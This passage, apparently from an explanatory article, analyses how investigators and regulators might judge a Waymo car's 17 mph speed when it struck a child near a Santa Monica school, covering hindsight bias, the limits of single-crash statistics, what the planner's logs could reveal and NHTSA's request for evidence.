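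The 15.9 mph threshold could be known only in hindsight, because it depends on exactly where the girl came out. With one metre less to brake, the car would have had to approach at about 13 mph to stop in time. A critic who says that the car should have been doing 15 mph because it would then have stopped is therefore reasoning backwards from the outcome. A defensible rule has to cover all the places where a child might emerge.

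Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. The girl's injuries were minor, which makes 17 mph seem tolerable. If she had run out a moment later, a car approaching the same way might have seriously injured her. Public opinion would then probably have been much harsher, even though the decision about speed would have been the same.

Investigators can reduce both effects by showing experienced drivers the car's camera footage of the approach, ending before the girl appears, and asking how fast they would drive. The investigators should mix in clips from mornings when nobody ran out, so that the drivers cannot guess which one ends in a crash. If most chose 10 mph, the case against 17 mph would no longer depend on the outcome. If their answers ranged from 8 to 20 mph, Waymo could fairly reply that competent drivers disagree.

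### What one crash can show

A single crash is weak evidence of how often a car's rule leads to harm. If a fleet has passed school queues n times and hit one child, the true rate per pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n (at 90% confidence), a more than ninetyfold range. KQED reports that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records, but two events in different circumstances don't narrow the range much. Even a good rule will sometimes lead to a collision, because no practical speed removes all risk.

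The log of a single crash can reveal much more about how a driverless car usually drives than one crash reveals about a person. Someone who drives too fast past a school may have had a momentary lapse that isn't typical of their driving, but a planner applies the same weights on every trip until someone changes the software. If the log shows that it chose 17 mph because the penalty for delay outweighed the risk of a hidden child, the fleet made the same trade-off at every other school it passed. Investigators could find that fault without a crash.

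Investigators would first need to rule out mapping or perception errors, such as a school missing from the map or children on the pavement whom the software failed to detect. Alternatively, the planner may have had no way to represent people it could not detect. That is harder to classify, but someone decided that the software was ready to drive past schools without that ability.

Driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone could mean that the software had slowed for the school or that the car was still accelerating away from the junction, so the speed alone does not show how cautious the car was. The speeds it had planned for the next few seconds would show which was true. A counterfactual replay without the school, the queue and the visible children could show whether these things had made the car more careful.

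Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones. Elsewhere, it proposes full disclosure after crashes and a commitment from regulators not to infer fault automatically from a bad outcome. Fixed requirements would make a car's conduct much easier to check. But Santa Monica already had a fixed 15 mph limit, and the girl was hit 40 feet past where it ended. The danger from the queue continued past the sign, so a developer still has to decide how quickly a car may speed up after the limit ends.

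NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the evidence needed to judge that decision. It asked how Waymo maps school zones, how its cars detect groups of children, how many times each car has driven through a school zone and why the software made the choices that led to the collision. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome.
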